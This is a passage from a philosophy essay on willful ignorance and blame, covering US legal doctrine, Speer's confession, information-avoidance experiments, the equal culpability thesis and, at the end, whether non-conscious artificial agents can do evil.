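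In his dissent, Anthony Kennedy, later a Supreme Court justice, imagined a child on holiday in Mexico whose mother gives him a gift-wrapped package. The child may be determined to take it home without learning what is inside, and so have a conscious purpose to avoid the truth, but he is completely innocent. Kennedy concluded that the judge should have told the jury that Jewell had to be aware of a high probability of drugs in the car. Browning agreed that this would have been better, but thought the judge's instruction implied it.

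Both judges took the phrase "high probability" from the Model Penal Code, a set of model criminal laws that the American Law Institute published in 1962 and many states have copied. Under the Code, a person knows that a fact exists if he is "aware of a high probability" of it, unless he "actually believes that it does not exist". Alex Sarch (2019), in *Criminally Ignorant*, finds two faults in this rule as an account of willful ignorance. It leaves out a courier who thinks there is a 30 or 40 per cent chance of drugs in a suitcase and deliberately doesn't look, and it includes one who puts the chance at 60 per cent but has no way to check and makes no effort to stay ignorant. Kenneth Simons, in *The Willful Blindness Doctrine*, also calls it misleading to treat the rule as a definition of willful blindness, the usual legal name for willful ignorance, because it doesn't require the person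 to avoid finding out. He adds that the drafters never said how high a "high" probability is, though they probably meant more than 50 per cent.

The drafters also limited the rule to facts that exist when the person acts, excluding the results of his conduct. The avoider suspects both that the camp is a killing centre, which is already a fact when he signs, and that the passengers will die, which is a result. A prosecutor relying on the Code would therefore have to focus on what the avoider suspected about the camp. According to Simons, courts have not applied willful blindness to results such as deaths, though in theory they could.

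The Supreme Court gave its own definition of willful blindness in 2011, in a dispute over deep fryers. The French company SEB had patented a fryer whose outside stays cool. Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer that wanted to supply a similar one to an American firm, bought an SEB fryer in Hong Kong, where it carried no American patent markings, and copied everything but the cosmetic features. It then hired a lawyer to check for patents without telling him it had copied SEB's design, and he did not find SEB's patent. In *Global-Tech v. SEB*, which FindLaw reprints, Justice Samuel Alito wrote that a willfully blind person must believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and must take "deliberate actions to avoid learning of that fact". He could think of no reason to withhold the information from the lawyer except to be able to deny knowledge later. Kennedy dissented again, this time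 alone, arguing that willful blindness is not knowledge and that judges should not extend a statute by analogy.

### Does it matter why he avoids the truth?

Alito required deliberate actions, and Pentalpha had taken one by keeping its lawyer uninformed. But people can also avoid the truth by not asking. Judges on the federal appeals court in Chicago have accepted this "psychological avoidance", which they once described as cutting off one's normal curiosity by an effort of will. They admit that it is hard to distinguish from a simple lack of curiosity. Simons finds the idea troubling because a jury could convict someone merely for deciding not to ask a question. The avoider is an easier case, since he gave his secretary an instruction and walked out of rooms. If he had only failed to make his telephone call, a court would have had to guess at his thoughts.

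Judges disagree more openly about motive. The Welsh legal scholar Glanville Williams, whom both Browning and Alito quote, thought a person is willfully blind only if he wants to be able to deny knowledge later, and so in effect intends to cheat the courts. Some American courts have adopted this requirement, but others have rejected it, including the Ninth Circuit, which heard Jewell's appeal. Its current model jury instruction, *4.9 Deliberate Ignorance*, requires only that the defendant was aware of a high probability that the fact was true and deliberately avoided learning the truth. It protects defendants who believed the opposite or were merely careless.

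Williams's requirement would excuse the avoider, because he isn't thinking about a trial and stays ignorant only for his own peace of mind. Aquinas had already allowed for this case by distinguishing wanting an excuse from wanting not to be held back. It would be strange to treat such a man as if he had simply overlooked something.

Sarch agrees that no special motive is necessary. On his account, a person is willfully ignorant if he has serious suspicions, short of practical certainty, and deliberately fails to take reasonably available steps to check them. Sarch prefers a broad reading of "deliberately", on which it is enough that the person knows his choice will keep him ignorant. In one of his examples, the head of a car company suspects that his managers are faking emissions tests. The executive turns down an investigation, saying that the money should go to the new headquarters, and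 forbids his advisers to mention the subject again. Even if he really did want the money for the building, he knew he was choosing not to find out whether the tests were faked.

The best argument for considering motives is that some people have good ones for remaining ignorant. Simons uses Deborah Hellman's examples of a lawyer who may have a professional duty not to investigate her doubts about a client's testimony, and a doctor who may have a similar duty not to find out whether a patient is reselling his medicine. Simons would at least require that the decision to remain ignorant be culpable. Lynch's condition that the person should know the truth handles these cases more neatly. If it is not the doctor's job to find out what his patient does with the pills, he isn't willfully ignorant, whatever his motive.

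### Willful ignorance without suspicion

Wieland thinks Lynch and the lawyers define willful ignorance too narrowly. On his account, ignorance is willful if a person should and could consider some truth about wrongdoing but does not, because it would be inconvenient. The truth may threaten something he wants to go on doing, his self-image, or someone he loves. He need not suspect anything or notice that he is avoiding the truth.

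But the inconvenience of the information has to cause the ignorance. Suppose someone phones every day with unwelcome news about your conduct, and you never answer because you dislike the phone. You miss inconvenient information, but not because it's inconvenient, so Wieland doesn't count you as willfully ignorant.

Wieland's main argument concerns shoppers. People who care about working conditions often suspect that a cheap shirt comes from a sweatshop, while people who don't care rarely think about it. If willful ignorance requires suspicion, only the shoppers who care can be willfully ignorant, even though both groups could find out equally easily. Wieland finds this counterintuitive.

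The indifferent shopper may be worse than the concerned one even if he isn't willfully ignorant, for instance because he cares too little about other people to wonder. Sarch classes such cases as a kind of negligence. In his example, a host dislikes a guest who is allergic to seafood. The host ought to realise that the salad dressing may contain traces of it, but without his noticing, his dislike keeps the thought from occurring to him. Sarch accepts that "willful" might be a reasonable word for this in everyday moral criticism. In criminal law, though, willful ignorance can substitute for knowledge, and he doubts that mere negligence could ever be bad enough to do the same.

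The narrower definition has another advantage. Someone who suspects the truth has a moment when he can decide to find out. The host has no such moment, so whether we can blame him depends on how we resolve the disputes about unwitting wrongdoing, not on any choice to remain ignorant.

| Account | What must he think? | What must he do? | Must he have a particular reason? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Williams | That the fact is probable | Refrain from confirming it | Yes, to be able to deny knowledge |
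| Jewell's trial judge | Not stated | Avoid the truth on purpose | No |
| Model Penal Code | That the fact is highly probable | Nothing | No |
| *Global-Tech* | That the fact is highly probable | Take deliberate actions to avoid learning it | No |
| Ninth Circuit today | That the fact is highly probable | Deliberately avoid learning it | No |
| Sarch | That there is a serious chance of it | Deliberately fail to check | No |
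| Lynch | That there is good reason to suspect it | Avoid finding out | Only that he does not want to know |
| Wieland | Nothing | Fail to consider it | Yes, that it is inconvenient |

Every account here except Williams's can count the avoider as willfully ignorant, though the courts would do so only if his suspicion was strong enough. Only Wieland's might cover the incurious official. If he failed to work out what the papers showed together because the answer would have made his working day unpleasant, Wieland would call his ignorance willful. If he was just bored by paperwork, his ignorance is genuine on every account, though still careless.

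### Recklessness, self-deception and thoughtlessness

Anyone who acts in willful ignorance is also reckless, as Sarch points out, because he knowingly takes a risk without good reason. But people can be reckless without being willfully ignorant. Agule imagines a version of Jewell who meets the stranger farther south, in Ensenada, and either never thinks of inspecting the car or realises that he couldn't find anything hidden in it. He drives more than a hundred kilometres to the border and thinks several times on the way that there are probably drugs in the car. He repeatedly takes the risk but does nothing to keep himself ignorant.

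Self-deception is easier to confuse with willful ignorance. David Jones, a philosopher who wrote a book about moral responsibility in the Holocaust, says its most prevalent form is the "purposeful evasion of unwanted truths", and thinks that successful evasion results in willful ignorance. But self-deception is puzzling in a way that willful ignorance is not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* sets out two paradoxes that arise if we treat it like deceiving someone else. The person must believe the truth in order to be the deceiver, but also believe the opposite in order to be deceived. It is also hard to see how he could carry out a plan to trick himself when he knows the plan.

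Lynch argues that willful ignorance raises neither problem. A willfully ignorant person has no contradictory beliefs, only a suspicion that fits his evidence, and he can be fully aware of what he is doing and still remain ignorant. A self-deceiver has already met strong evidence and has to explain it away, so he makes excuses and finds fault with the people who bring him bad news. The deception ends as soon as he fully recognises what he is doing. Lynch (2017) later argued, in *An Agentive Non-Intentionalist Theory of Self-Deception*, that people end up deceived through their own intentional actions without intending to deceive themselves.

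Jones's view is still understandable, because willful ignorance can lead to self-deception. The avoider may go for months without reading a report and gradually persuade himself that his colleague's remark over lunch meant nothing. Once he is convinced, he no longer suspects anything, so he is no longer willfully ignorant in Lynch's sense. He is also legally safer than an avoider who still has suspicions, because under the Model Penal Code a person who actually believes that a fact does not exist does not know it, however badly he reasoned.

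Thoughtlessness in Arendt's sense is nearly the opposite of willful avoidance. Someone who avoids learning about the camp has to think about it enough to know which reports to keep off his desk and which conversations to leave. Arendt's Eichmann didn't need to do this, because he knew the facts and had no doubts about them or about his duty. Even if the yellow station at Lvov drove an unwelcome thought from his mind, he already knew what he had seen at Minsk. At most he could have been avoiding the question of whether it was wrong.

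### Speer's confession

Albert Speer, Hitler's architect and later his armaments minister, seems to be a clear example of willful ignorance. The Nuremberg judges sentenced him to twenty years in prison, chiefly for using slave labour. In his memoirs, he recalls that in 1944 his friend Karl Hanke, a regional Nazi leader, warned him never to accept an invitation to inspect a certain concentration camp, probably Auschwitz. Speer writes that he didn't question Hanke, Himmler or Hitler because "I did not want to know what was happening there", and that he was afraid of finding something that might have made him change course. He called this deliberate blindness and said he still felt personally responsible for Auschwitz.

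If we take Speer at his word, as Lynch does for the sake of argument, he meets every condition. Hanke's warning gave him good reason to suspect the worst without proving it, he could easily have found out more as a minister, and he says plainly why he didn't. His motive, the wish not to be held back, is also the one Aquinas described.

But there is strong evidence that Speer already knew. On 6 October 1943, Himmler gave the second of his Posen speeches to the party's regional leaders and defended the killing of children. Speer had spoken at the same conference that day, and Himmler's speech addressed him by name. In 1971 the historian Erich Goldhagen argued that Speer must have heard it, and Speer replied that he had already left. That December, however, he wrote privately to Hélène Jeanty, the widow of a Belgian resistance fighter, that he had been present when Himmler announced that all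 the Jews would be killed. The letter became public in 2007.

Historians have also found that Speer's ministry approved building materials for a large expansion of Auschwitz in September 1942 and that two of his officials inspected the camp the following spring. These records don't show exactly what he learned from his staff, but his letter to Jeanty is hard to dismiss because in it he admits what he had spent years denying. If the admission is true, he already knew about the murders, rather than merely suspecting them, months before Hanke warned him.

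Speer's confession that he had closed his eyes was probably a cover for having known. It let him accept responsibility, which impressed many readers, while still denying that he knew. His story clearly illustrates willful ignorance, even though it is probably false. When someone says that he chose not to know, we have to ask both whether he suspected nothing and whether he knew all along.

### Experiments on not looking

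In an experiment, researchers can watch people choose not to know, without relying on their memoirs. In 2007 Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Kuang published the study that most later work copies. Each volunteer chose between option A, which paid the volunteer $6 and a stranger $1, and option B, which paid each of them $5. When volunteers could see all four amounts, 14 out of 19, or 74 per cent, chose the equal split.

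Another group saw only their own payments, $6 for A and $5 for B. They knew that the stranger's payments were equally likely to be the same as before or reversed, and that if they were reversed, A would be better for both of them. They could find out which by clicking a button, at no cost. Of these 32 volunteers, 14 (44 per cent) did not click. In the cases where A did hurt the stranger, only 6 out of 16 chose the fair division, about half the earlier rate.

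In 2023, Linh Vu and colleagues combined the results of such experiments in a meta-analysis covering 33,603 decisions by 6,531 people, and the original finding held. On average, 40 per cent avoided information they could easily have had. People who were free to remain ignorant acted generously 15.6 percentage points less often than people who received the information automatically.

It is harder to say how many of these people were willfully ignorant. They knew of a substantial risk and could settle the question with one click, so they met the first three of Lynch's conditions, but the experiments don't directly show why they didn't click. Wieland (2017), in *Responsibility for strategic ignorance*, describes such participants as avoiding information to act egoistically. That fits the drop in generosity, but some of them may have had no interest in the stranger's payment, or may have thought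 it acceptable to choose without looking. Vu and her colleagues found that people who chose to look were 7 percentage points more generous than people who received the information automatically. This suggests that some people look because they already mean to be generous, so those who don't look are a less generous group.

Vu and her colleagues think the results also fit people who want an excuse to keep thinking well of themselves. Christine Exley and Judd Kessler tested this explanation with more than six thousand people in a study published the same year. They compared the usual game with versions in which avoiding the information could not protect anyone's image. Concern for image led some people to avoid information, but much less than researchers had expected. Much of the avoidance in these games may therefore come from inattention, confusion or reluctance to take an extra step.

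An earlier study by Zachary Grossman supports the same conclusion. He varied what people had to do to stay ignorant of the stranger's payments. The share who stayed ignorant was 45 per cent when people had to click to see the payments, 25 per cent when they had to click either to see them or to stay ignorant, and 3 per cent when the payments would appear unless they clicked to prevent it.

Many of Grossman's volunteers were willing to stay ignorant when it suited them, but very few acted to avoid information they would otherwise have received. Those who simply didn't look did, at most, what the Chicago judges call psychological avoidance. Only the 3 per cent clearly took the kind of deliberate action that Alito required. The avoider belongs with them, because he told his secretary to file the camp's reports, which would otherwise have reached his desk. He also had far more to lose by reading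 them than a volunteer with a dollar at stake.

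## Is willful ignorance as blameworthy as knowledge?

The careerist knows what happens at the camp, while the avoider only suspects it. An American court could in principle convict them both of a crime that requires knowledge, because judges let willful ignorance substitute for knowledge. Judges usually justify this by the equal culpability thesis, the claim that acting in willful ignorance is as blameworthy as acting with knowledge. Judge Browning relied on it when he upheld Charles Jewell's conviction for the marijuana in his car.

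The thesis is surprising, because people normally deserve more blame the surer they are of the harm. Simons compares a courier who is almost certain that his package contains drugs with one who puts the chance at 20 per cent. Other things being equal, the first is more culpable, because he goes ahead despite a much higher risk of committing the crime. The avoider is less sure than the careerist, so if they are equally to blame, something about his avoidance must add to his blame. Simons therefore describes willful ignorance as "recklessness plus".

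Courts also have a practical reason for the rule. Browning warned that without it, drug couriers would avoid learning what they were carrying. This justifies punishing the avoider, but it doesn't show that he is as blameworthy as the careerist. A city may likewise need heavy fines to stop people parking in front of hospitals, whether or not the drivers are very blameworthy.

Sarch distinguishes two ways of reading the thesis. On the first, a willfully ignorant person is guilty if he is as blameworthy as at least one person whom a court could convict of knowingly committing the same crime. This sets the standard far too low. Sarch imagines a secretary whose domineering boss bullies her into helping with a fraud she knows about. The pressure falls just short of a legal excuse, so she is guilty but not very blameworthy. An accountant who is slightly lazy about checking a client's books might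 be just as blameworthy, but it would be absurd to treat him as if he knew of the client's fraud.

The thesis is better read as a comparison between two people who do the same thing in the same circumstances, except that one knows the crucial fact and the other is willfully ignorant of it. On this reading, the willfully ignorant person is at least as much to blame. According to Sarch, most federal courts accept this without asking why the person stayed ignorant. The careerist and the avoider don't fit this comparison perfectly, since one wants a promotion and the other wants peace of mind, but neither motive does much to excuse a thousand deaths.

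### Couriers, lawyers and doctors

Husak and Callender found in *Wilful Ignorance, Knowledge, and the "Equal Culpability" Thesis* (1994) that judges and scholars often asserted that willful ignorance is as blameworthy as knowledge, but hardly ever defended the claim. The one explicit argument they found came from Rollin Perkins and Ronald Boyce, who wrote that no honest person would deliberately avoid the truth for fear of learning that his plans were illegal. Husak and Callender agree, but reply that this shows only that the willfully ignorant are dishonest, and dishonest people are not all equally to blame. They expect some willfully ignorant people to be less culpable than those who know, some equally culpable and some more.

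They suspect that many willfully ignorant defendants are less culpable because they play a small part in the crime. The typical defendant is a courier who carries drugs for a fixed fee, since the people who organise a smuggling scheme can hardly remain ignorant of it. But a courier who opens the suitcase, sees the drugs and travels on plays just as small a part, so this is a reason to be lenient with couriers whether or not they are ignorant. To test the equal culpability thesis, we have to compare the willfully ignorant courier with the courier who knows, not with the head of the gang.

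Husak and Callender also argue that, even if the thesis were true, a court should not convict someone of a crime that requires knowledge just because he is as culpable as someone who knew. Many people think an assassin who misses is as culpable as one who kills, but no court may convict him of murder, because murder requires a death. They compare the reasoning behind a conviction based on equal culpability with the Nazi "principle of analogy", which allowed judges to punish acts that no statute covered if they thought the offender deserved it. Sarch answers that legislatures can write willful ignorance into their statutes. Either way, the objection limits what courts may do but doesn't settle how much a willfully ignorant person is to blame.

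In *Willfully Blind for Good Reason* (2009), Deborah Hellman raises a more direct problem. She argues that a lawyer who suspects her client of planning perjury and a doctor who suspects his patient of lying about her pain are both justified in keeping themselves ignorant. A defendant needs a lawyer who will present his side, and patients in real pain would suffer if doctors investigated everyone who asked for relief. Luban (1999), in *Contrived Ignorance*, describes how defence lawyers avoid learning too much. They rarely ask a client whether he did it. Instead, they ask what evidence he thinks the police have, and they cut him off if he seems eager to confess.

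The lawyer may well want to be able to deny knowledge later, the motive that Husak and Callender think makes ignorance willful. If Hellman is right that she does nothing wrong, that motive alone can't make her as culpable as someone who knowingly presents false testimony. Hellman proposes that willful ignorance is culpable only when the decision to remain ignorant is unjustified.

The avoider has no such justification. But Hellman's rule divides decisions only into justified and unjustified, and some fall just short of being justified. Simons cites Sarch's example of a drug manufacturer that declines to investigate a possible danger to a few patients because the delay would keep a valuable treatment from many others. Even if the manufacturer ought to investigate, its decision is nearly justified, so it seems less culpable than if it sold the drug knowing that those few patients would suffer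 severe harm.

### What would he have done?

Luban's own test depends on what the willfully ignorant person would have done if he had known. If he would have gone ahead anyway, his ignorance made no difference to his conduct, and he is as culpable as someone who knew. If he would have stopped, he is less culpable.

By Luban's test, the avoider is less blameworthy than the careerist, because he doubts that he could go on signing if he knew. A more callous man, who has the reports filed unread because they are dull and would sign whatever they contained, is as blameworthy as the careerist by the same test.

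The test wrongly judges people for something they never did. Sarch imagines a vandal who would gladly have committed terrorism given the chance. Courts would punish him only for the vandalism. Sarch wants a theory of culpability that respects this limit by counting a willingness to do wrong only if the person's actions show it.

Webster (2021), in *How to theorise about the criminal law*, questions whether the limit has to come from a theory of culpability. She suggests that the vandal's willingness might make him more blameworthy, but that courts have separate reasons to ignore it, such as the difficulty of proving it. This is a good defence of Luban's test outside the courtroom. If a friend avoids every chance to learn that an investment is worthless and then sells it to you, you will want to know whether he would have sold it even if he had known.

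But willingness can't be all that matters, even outside the courtroom. Suppose again that the hater visits the model village and believes what he sees. He would have signed more eagerly if he had known the truth, but he has not knowingly sent anyone to their death. Luban can reply that his test applies only to people who chose to be ignorant. But then the choice must matter too, and the test doesn't measure how much.

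The test also assigns less blame to the person whose avoidance did more damage. If the avoider had read the reports, he might have refused to sign, so by avoiding them he removed an obstacle to the killing. The more callous man would have signed anyway. The avoider has the better conscience, but he deserves some blame for taking steps to keep it from interfering.

### Adding up the blame

Sarch treats the avoidance as blameworthy in itself. He argues in Sarch (2014), in *Equal Culpability and the Scope of the Willful Ignorance Doctrine*, and later in *Criminally Ignorant* that people have a duty to investigate their suspicions reasonably before they act. He restricts the equal culpability thesis to willful ignorance that involves "a sufficiently culpable breach of the duty to reasonably inform oneself" (quoted in Webster).

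Applied to the avoider, the reasoning goes as follows:

1. He suspects that the passengers will die and signs anyway. This is reckless, but recklessness is less culpable than knowledge.
2. He could find out with one telephone call and refuses to make it. This breaches his duty to inform himself, for which he deserves further blame.
3. If the second amount of blame is large enough to cover the gap between recklessness and knowledge, he is as culpable as the careerist.

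Ferzan, in *Sarch, Alexander. Criminally Ignorant*, sums up the claim in the same way, as two culpabilities that together equal the culpability of knowledge.

Suppose the careerist deserves 100 units of blame, and an official who shares the avoider's suspicion but cannot check it deserves 60. For the avoider to be as blameworthy as the careerist, his refusal to telephone must add 40. It should add a lot, because a thousand lives are at stake, the check is easy and his reason for not making it is poor. The drug manufacturer's refusal to investigate adds much less, because its reason is nearly good enough. The refusal of Hellman's lawyer adds nothing if she has no duty to investigate. Sarch can therefore explain why these cases differ without asking what anyone would have done.

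However, his wording specifies what a jury should add up but not how much each part contributes to the total. A breach is presumably "sufficiently culpable" if it brings the total up to the level of knowledge, but then the restricted thesis is close to being true by definition.

Another objection is that the two amounts of blame belong to different acts. The avoider gave his secretary an instruction one day and signed an order on another, and he could be to blame for each without the first making the second any worse. Kirfel, Bunk and colleagues (2023) report in *Father, don't forgive them, for they could have known what they're doing* that the philosopher W. D. Ross held a similar view. He thought ignorance excuses the act itself equally, however it came about, even if the person is to blame for becoming ignorant. This is most convincing when the avoidance is long past and the person can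 no longer correct it. But the avoider could still have telephoned just before he signed, so he. was again refusing to find out when he signed.

Adding the blame for taking a risk to the blame for refusing to check can also count the same fault twice. A doctor who gives a risky drug in an emergency, with no time for a test, is less reckless than one who has the time and doesn't bother. Likewise, the willfully ignorant person's risk is unjustified partly because he could so easily have checked. To count his refusal only once, the blame for taking the risk must be limited to what he would deserve if he had been unable to check.

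In *Beyond Willful Ignorance*, Sarch (2017) extends his reasoning to people who never set out to remain ignorant but recklessly let their ignorance continue. He argues that some of them, such as lawyers and accountants who could uncover their clients' frauds, are as culpable as people who know. But he thinks no kind of culpable ignorance can by itself substitute for purpose. On his view, then, the avoider's choice to leave reports unread could never substitute for the special intent that genocide requires.

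### What a missed telephone call reveals

Yaffe (2018) tries to establish the equal culpability thesis without relying on two separate wrongs. He thinks knowledge matters to blame because acting knowingly reveals how little weight a person gives to other people's interests. He then uses a simple formal model to argue that someone who does not inquire reveals exactly the same degree of disregard.

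A simple calculation shows how this could be true. Suppose signing is worth 10 points to each official. We can then work out from each official's actions how much the passengers' deaths could matter to him.

- The careerist is certain that they will die and signs. With him, the deaths must weigh less than 10.
- A second official thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that they will die and has no way to check. He signs if 40 per cent of the weight he gives their deaths is less than 10, so their deaths could weigh almost 25 with him.
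- The avoider also puts the chance at 40 per cent, but he can find out for nothing. If the deaths weighed more than 10 with him, the telephone call would be worth making. He could refuse to sign if the news was bad and sign as before if it was good. Since he doesn't call, they can't weigh more than 10 with him, which is the same limit as for the careerist.

The result depends on how the check might go wrong. If the man who answers the telephone sometimes conceals the killing, nothing changes, because the call may not help but can't do harm. If he sometimes reports killings that are not happening, the official could lose his 10 points for nothing by calling. He might then avoid the call even if the deaths mattered slightly more to him than the 10 points, so his avoidance reveals less than knowledge would. Yaffe draws the same two conclusions about tests that miss the truth and tests that raise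 false alarms.

The argument is elegant, but it assumes that the deaths weigh the same with the official whether he suspects them or reads about them. If an official that consistent skips a reliable check that is no burden to him, he would have signed anyway, so Yaffe and Luban would agree about him. The argument fits the harder man well but the avoider badly, because the avoider expects the deaths to weigh more with him once he knows about them, which is why he doesn't want to know. The call would also take away his peace of mind, and the more burdensome a check is, the less avoiding it shows about what someone would have done with the answer.

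In *Ignorance Lost* (2018), Sarch replies that Yaffe's view only seems to have an advantage over his own, and that Yaffe probably relies covertly on a sum as well. He has a point, at least about the avoider. If the missed call doesn't prove that the avoider cares as little as the careerist, then it must be wrong in itself for him to be as blameworthy as the careerist.

### How ordinary people judge

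Kirfel and colleagues ran three experiments on how people judge willful ignorance. In the first, 201 participants read about company executives deciding whether to launch a product. In one story, Taylor is considering a fertiliser that may harm wildlife. A new study shows that it does, and Taylor reads a report on the existing research. The report either leaves out the study, mentions it without its findings, or gives the findings. In the second case, Taylor either looks up the findings or decides not to. In every version, Taylor then launches the fertiliser, and it kills wildlife.

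Each participant saw one executive of each kind and rated from 0 to 10 how responsible the executive was and how likely the executive had thought the harm was. Participants rated willfully ignorant executives as more responsible than accidentally ignorant ones, but less responsible than those who knew. How an executive had come to know made no difference. Participants also thought that willfully ignorant executives had considered the harm more likely than accidentally ignorant ones had.

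In the second experiment, the researchers removed this last difference by telling the 395 participants how likely the executive thought the harm was. Ignorant executives put the chance at either 20 or 50 per cent, and knowing ones at 100 per cent. The table gives the average responsibility ratings calculated from the researchers' statistical estimates.

| Executive | First experiment | Second experiment |
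|---|---|---|
| Ignorant by accident | 6.2 | 7.6 |
| Willfully ignorant | 7.9 | 8.5 |
| Knew from the report | 9.4 | 9.2 |
| Knew from looking up the study | 9.4 | 9.1 |

The gap in blame between accidental and willful ignorance fell from about 1.7 points to 0.9, so part of the extra blame in the first experiment probably came from participants guessing what the executive suspected. Oddly, participants held executives who saw a 50 per cent chance of harm no more responsible than those who saw a 20 per cent chance. They also thought a willfully ignorant executive was more likely to have launched the product even with full knowledge.

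The third experiment tested this second guess. Its 194 participants read only about ignorant executives, who all put the chance of harm at 50 per cent. The stories stated whether the executives would still have launched the product had they known about the harm. Ratings were about 1.2 points higher for executives who would have launched it, a bigger difference than willfulness made. For these executives, the gap between willful and accidental ignorance was about 0.6 points smaller, but it did not disappear.

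The accidentally ignorant executives are not much like the deceived official, because they knew from the start that the product might do harm and launched it anyway. That may explain why people held them so responsible. The ratings also concern responsibility for environmental damage, and people might judge a mass killing differently. Still, people rated willful ignorance between accidental ignorance and knowledge, which counts against the equal culpability thesis as a description of ordinary opinion.

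*A framework for blaming willful ignorance* (Kirfel, Gerstenberg and Zultan, 2025) reviews these and other studies and finds the same order. It proposes that when someone chooses not to know, people infer what he already suspected, what he would have done with the information, and what sort of person he is. In a study by Kirfel and Ivar Hannikainen, for instance, participants expected willfully ignorant defendants to steal in a game about dividing money and unsuspecting ones to share fairly. Katarina Kovacevic and colleagues found that people blamed the willfully ignorant less when the information was costly to get.

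### When the inferences are fair

These inferences explain why people blame the willfully ignorant more, but the extra blame is fair only if the inferences are true. The inference about suspicion is often true, since people seldom make an effort to avoid news they have no reason to fear. Webster notes that courts in England and Wales plausibly use willful ignorance as evidence that the defendant knew. But this inference gives us a reason to blame the avoider for what he suspected, not for avoiding the truth, so it adds no further reason to blame him once we know how much he suspected.

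The inference that the person would have acted the same way had he known is less reliable. Kirfel and her co-authors point out that a rational person values information only if it could change a decision, so it is natural to think that someone who avoids it would have done the same thing anyway. Yaffe argues similarly. But in the money-sharing experiment by Dana, Weber and Kuang, volunteers were far less likely to choose the fair division when they could avoid seeing what the stranger would get. This suggests that many people choose ignorance because knowledge would change what they do. If we assume that the avoider would have signed anyway, we may be blaming him for callousness he doesn't have.

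Judging his character from one choice is even riskier, and a correct judgment might show only that he is a bad man, not that this act was worse. But inferences about suspicion and willingness can't fully explain the results of the third experiment. The stories fixed both, and people still held the willfully ignorant somewhat more responsible. Kirfel and colleagues suggest that people may think an executive has a duty to find out. If so, ordinary opinion gives Sarch some support, though the remaining gap is small, which suggests that most people don't think breaching that duty makes someone much more responsible.

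### The avoider between the other two

The avoider is probably a little less to blame than the careerist. The careerist knows about the deaths and prefers his promotion. The avoider might have refused to sign if he had let himself look, and that small concern for the passengers should count for something, but not much, because he used it only to protect himself. His refusal to look is about as bad as a failure to inquire can be, because so many lives were at stake and he could easily have found out. If he would have signed whatever he learned, this difference disappears and the equal culpability thesis is true of him.

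The incurious official deserves clearly less blame than either. He is to blame for his negligence because he had the evidence and could understand it, but he never chose to ignore a suspicion. Sarch argues that some especially bad forms of unawareness can make a negligent person as culpable as a reckless one. Even then, the incurious official would be less culpable than the avoider, who is reckless and also refuses to find out.

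It could be different if he never asked because the passengers meant nothing to him. Harman and Arpaly, who judge people by how much they care, might blame him as much as the avoider or more, since the avoider was at least troubled enough to leave the room. The indifferent man may well be the worse man, but the avoider is more to blame for sending the train because he had a definite reason to stop before he signed and chose to ignore it.

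## Can an agent without consciousness do evil?

All six officials can feel hunger, boredom and fear. There is something it is like to be each of them, which philosophers call phenomenal consciousness. For most of history nobody needed to ask whether evil requires consciousness, because only conscious beings made decisions such as who should board a train.

Suppose the transport ministry replaces its official with a computer program. When an order arrives, the program finds an engine and a free line, and a thousand people travel to the camp and die. Someone might say that the program helped to cause these deaths, that it did wrong, or that it deserves blame, and each claim is harder to defend than the one before.

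In her Oxford thesis, *On Artificial Moral Agency* (2025), the philosopher Jen Semler distinguishes beings whose acts can be morally wrong from beings whom others can hold responsible for their acts. In her example, Tommy destroys Marvin's house, and our judgment depends on whether Tommy is a gust of wind, a giraffe or a human being. In people, wrongdoing and responsibility usually go together, but if Rosen is right about the ancient slaveholder, that man did wrong without deserving blame.

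Something can cause harm without being conscious, as earthquakes do. But consciousness may matter to whether something can do wrong, because a wrongdoer must be able to understand moral demands, and perhaps nobody can understand why suffering matters without having suffered. It may also matter to blame, because we blame people partly to make them feel guilty, and a being without experiences can't feel guilt.

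People disagree about whether any present AI system is conscious. Philosophers often set that dispute aside by imagining a zombie, an exact physical copy of a human being that has no experiences. It complains about the cold and cries at sad films, but it feels neither cold nor sadness. A zombie copy of the careerist would make the same plans, give the same reasons and sign the same order to get the same promotion. Some philosophers doubt that such a creature is possible, but imagining it makes the question precise, because it differs from the careerist only in having no experiences.

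### Evil without a mind

The philosopher Luciano Floridi and the computer scientist J. W. Sanders think that something without a mind can do evil. In *Artificial evil and the foundation of computer ethics* (2001), they start from the traditional division between moral evil, which people are responsible for, and natural evil, such as floods and disease. As people gain power over nature, some natural evils become moral ones, so a death from smallpox would now be somebody's fault. But some cases seem to fit neither category, such as when a patient dies because traffic delays the ambulance, or when a monitor restarts during an operation because its software conflicts with another program.

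Floridi and Sanders use "artificial evil" to mean any evil that artificial agents produce. They define an agent broadly, as anything that starts a change in its surroundings, and classify agents by whether they are natural or artificial and whether they are autonomous, meaning that they regulate themselves. Among natural agents, people and animals are autonomous, but a flood is not. Among artificial agents, a robot or a software virus is autonomous, but traffic and inflation are not.

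One objection is that artificial evil is only evil that people do through machines. Floridi and Sanders accept this for things like pollution, which depend directly on what people do. For autonomous programs, they prefer a comparison with parents and children, since we don't normally blame parents for everything their grown children do. Some programs make choices at random, and others change their behaviour through experience in ways their makers can't explain. They argue that a person who gives away a coin is hardly responsible for decisions that others make by tossing it. This is too generous to programmers, since someone who supplies a coin for choosing whom to shoot is not innocent. But even if a programmer is to blame, it doesn't follow that the program is to blame too.

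To call these events evil, Floridi and Sanders have to separate being the source of an evil from being responsible for it. They count an action as evil if it does, or could do, severe and unnecessary damage to whatever it affects. The philosopher John Kekes holds that an evil action always reflects badly on the agent, who is responsible for it. Floridi and Sanders reply that evil can be unintentional, as when Oedipus killed a man without knowing it was his father. They compare artificial agents to pets, which can do terrible things without being morally responsible. In their view, an animal or program that regularly does such damage is evil in a derivative sense, even though it has no understanding, intent or free choice.

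In a later paper, *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004), they call this approach "mind-less morality" and set three conditions for agency. An agent is interactive if it changes in response to a stimulus, autonomous if it can change without one, and adaptable if it can change the rules by which it changes. *A Study and Evaluation of the Mindless Morality Theory* (Aboumohammadi Ardakan and Zakeri, 2026) gives some examples. A rock meets none of the conditions. A pendulum is only autonomous, and a thermostat is interactive and adaptable but not autonomous. A program that learns as it sorts job applications meets all three, so it can count as a moral agent.

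Whether something meets the conditions depends on what Floridi and Sanders call the level of abstraction, meaning the features an observer chooses to describe. The observer also sets a moral threshold on those features. An agent is good if all its actions respect the threshold and evil if any of them violates it.

Critics have objected to making moral agency depend on the observer. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* concludes that a program is not a moral agent if its designer can see that a fixed table controls everything it does, even if it looks adaptable to the user. Aboumohammadi Ardakan and Zakeri add that a program can play a moral role without being a moral agent in the strict sense. For instance, a program that decides who gets a job can affect whether applicants receive justice without understanding what justice is.

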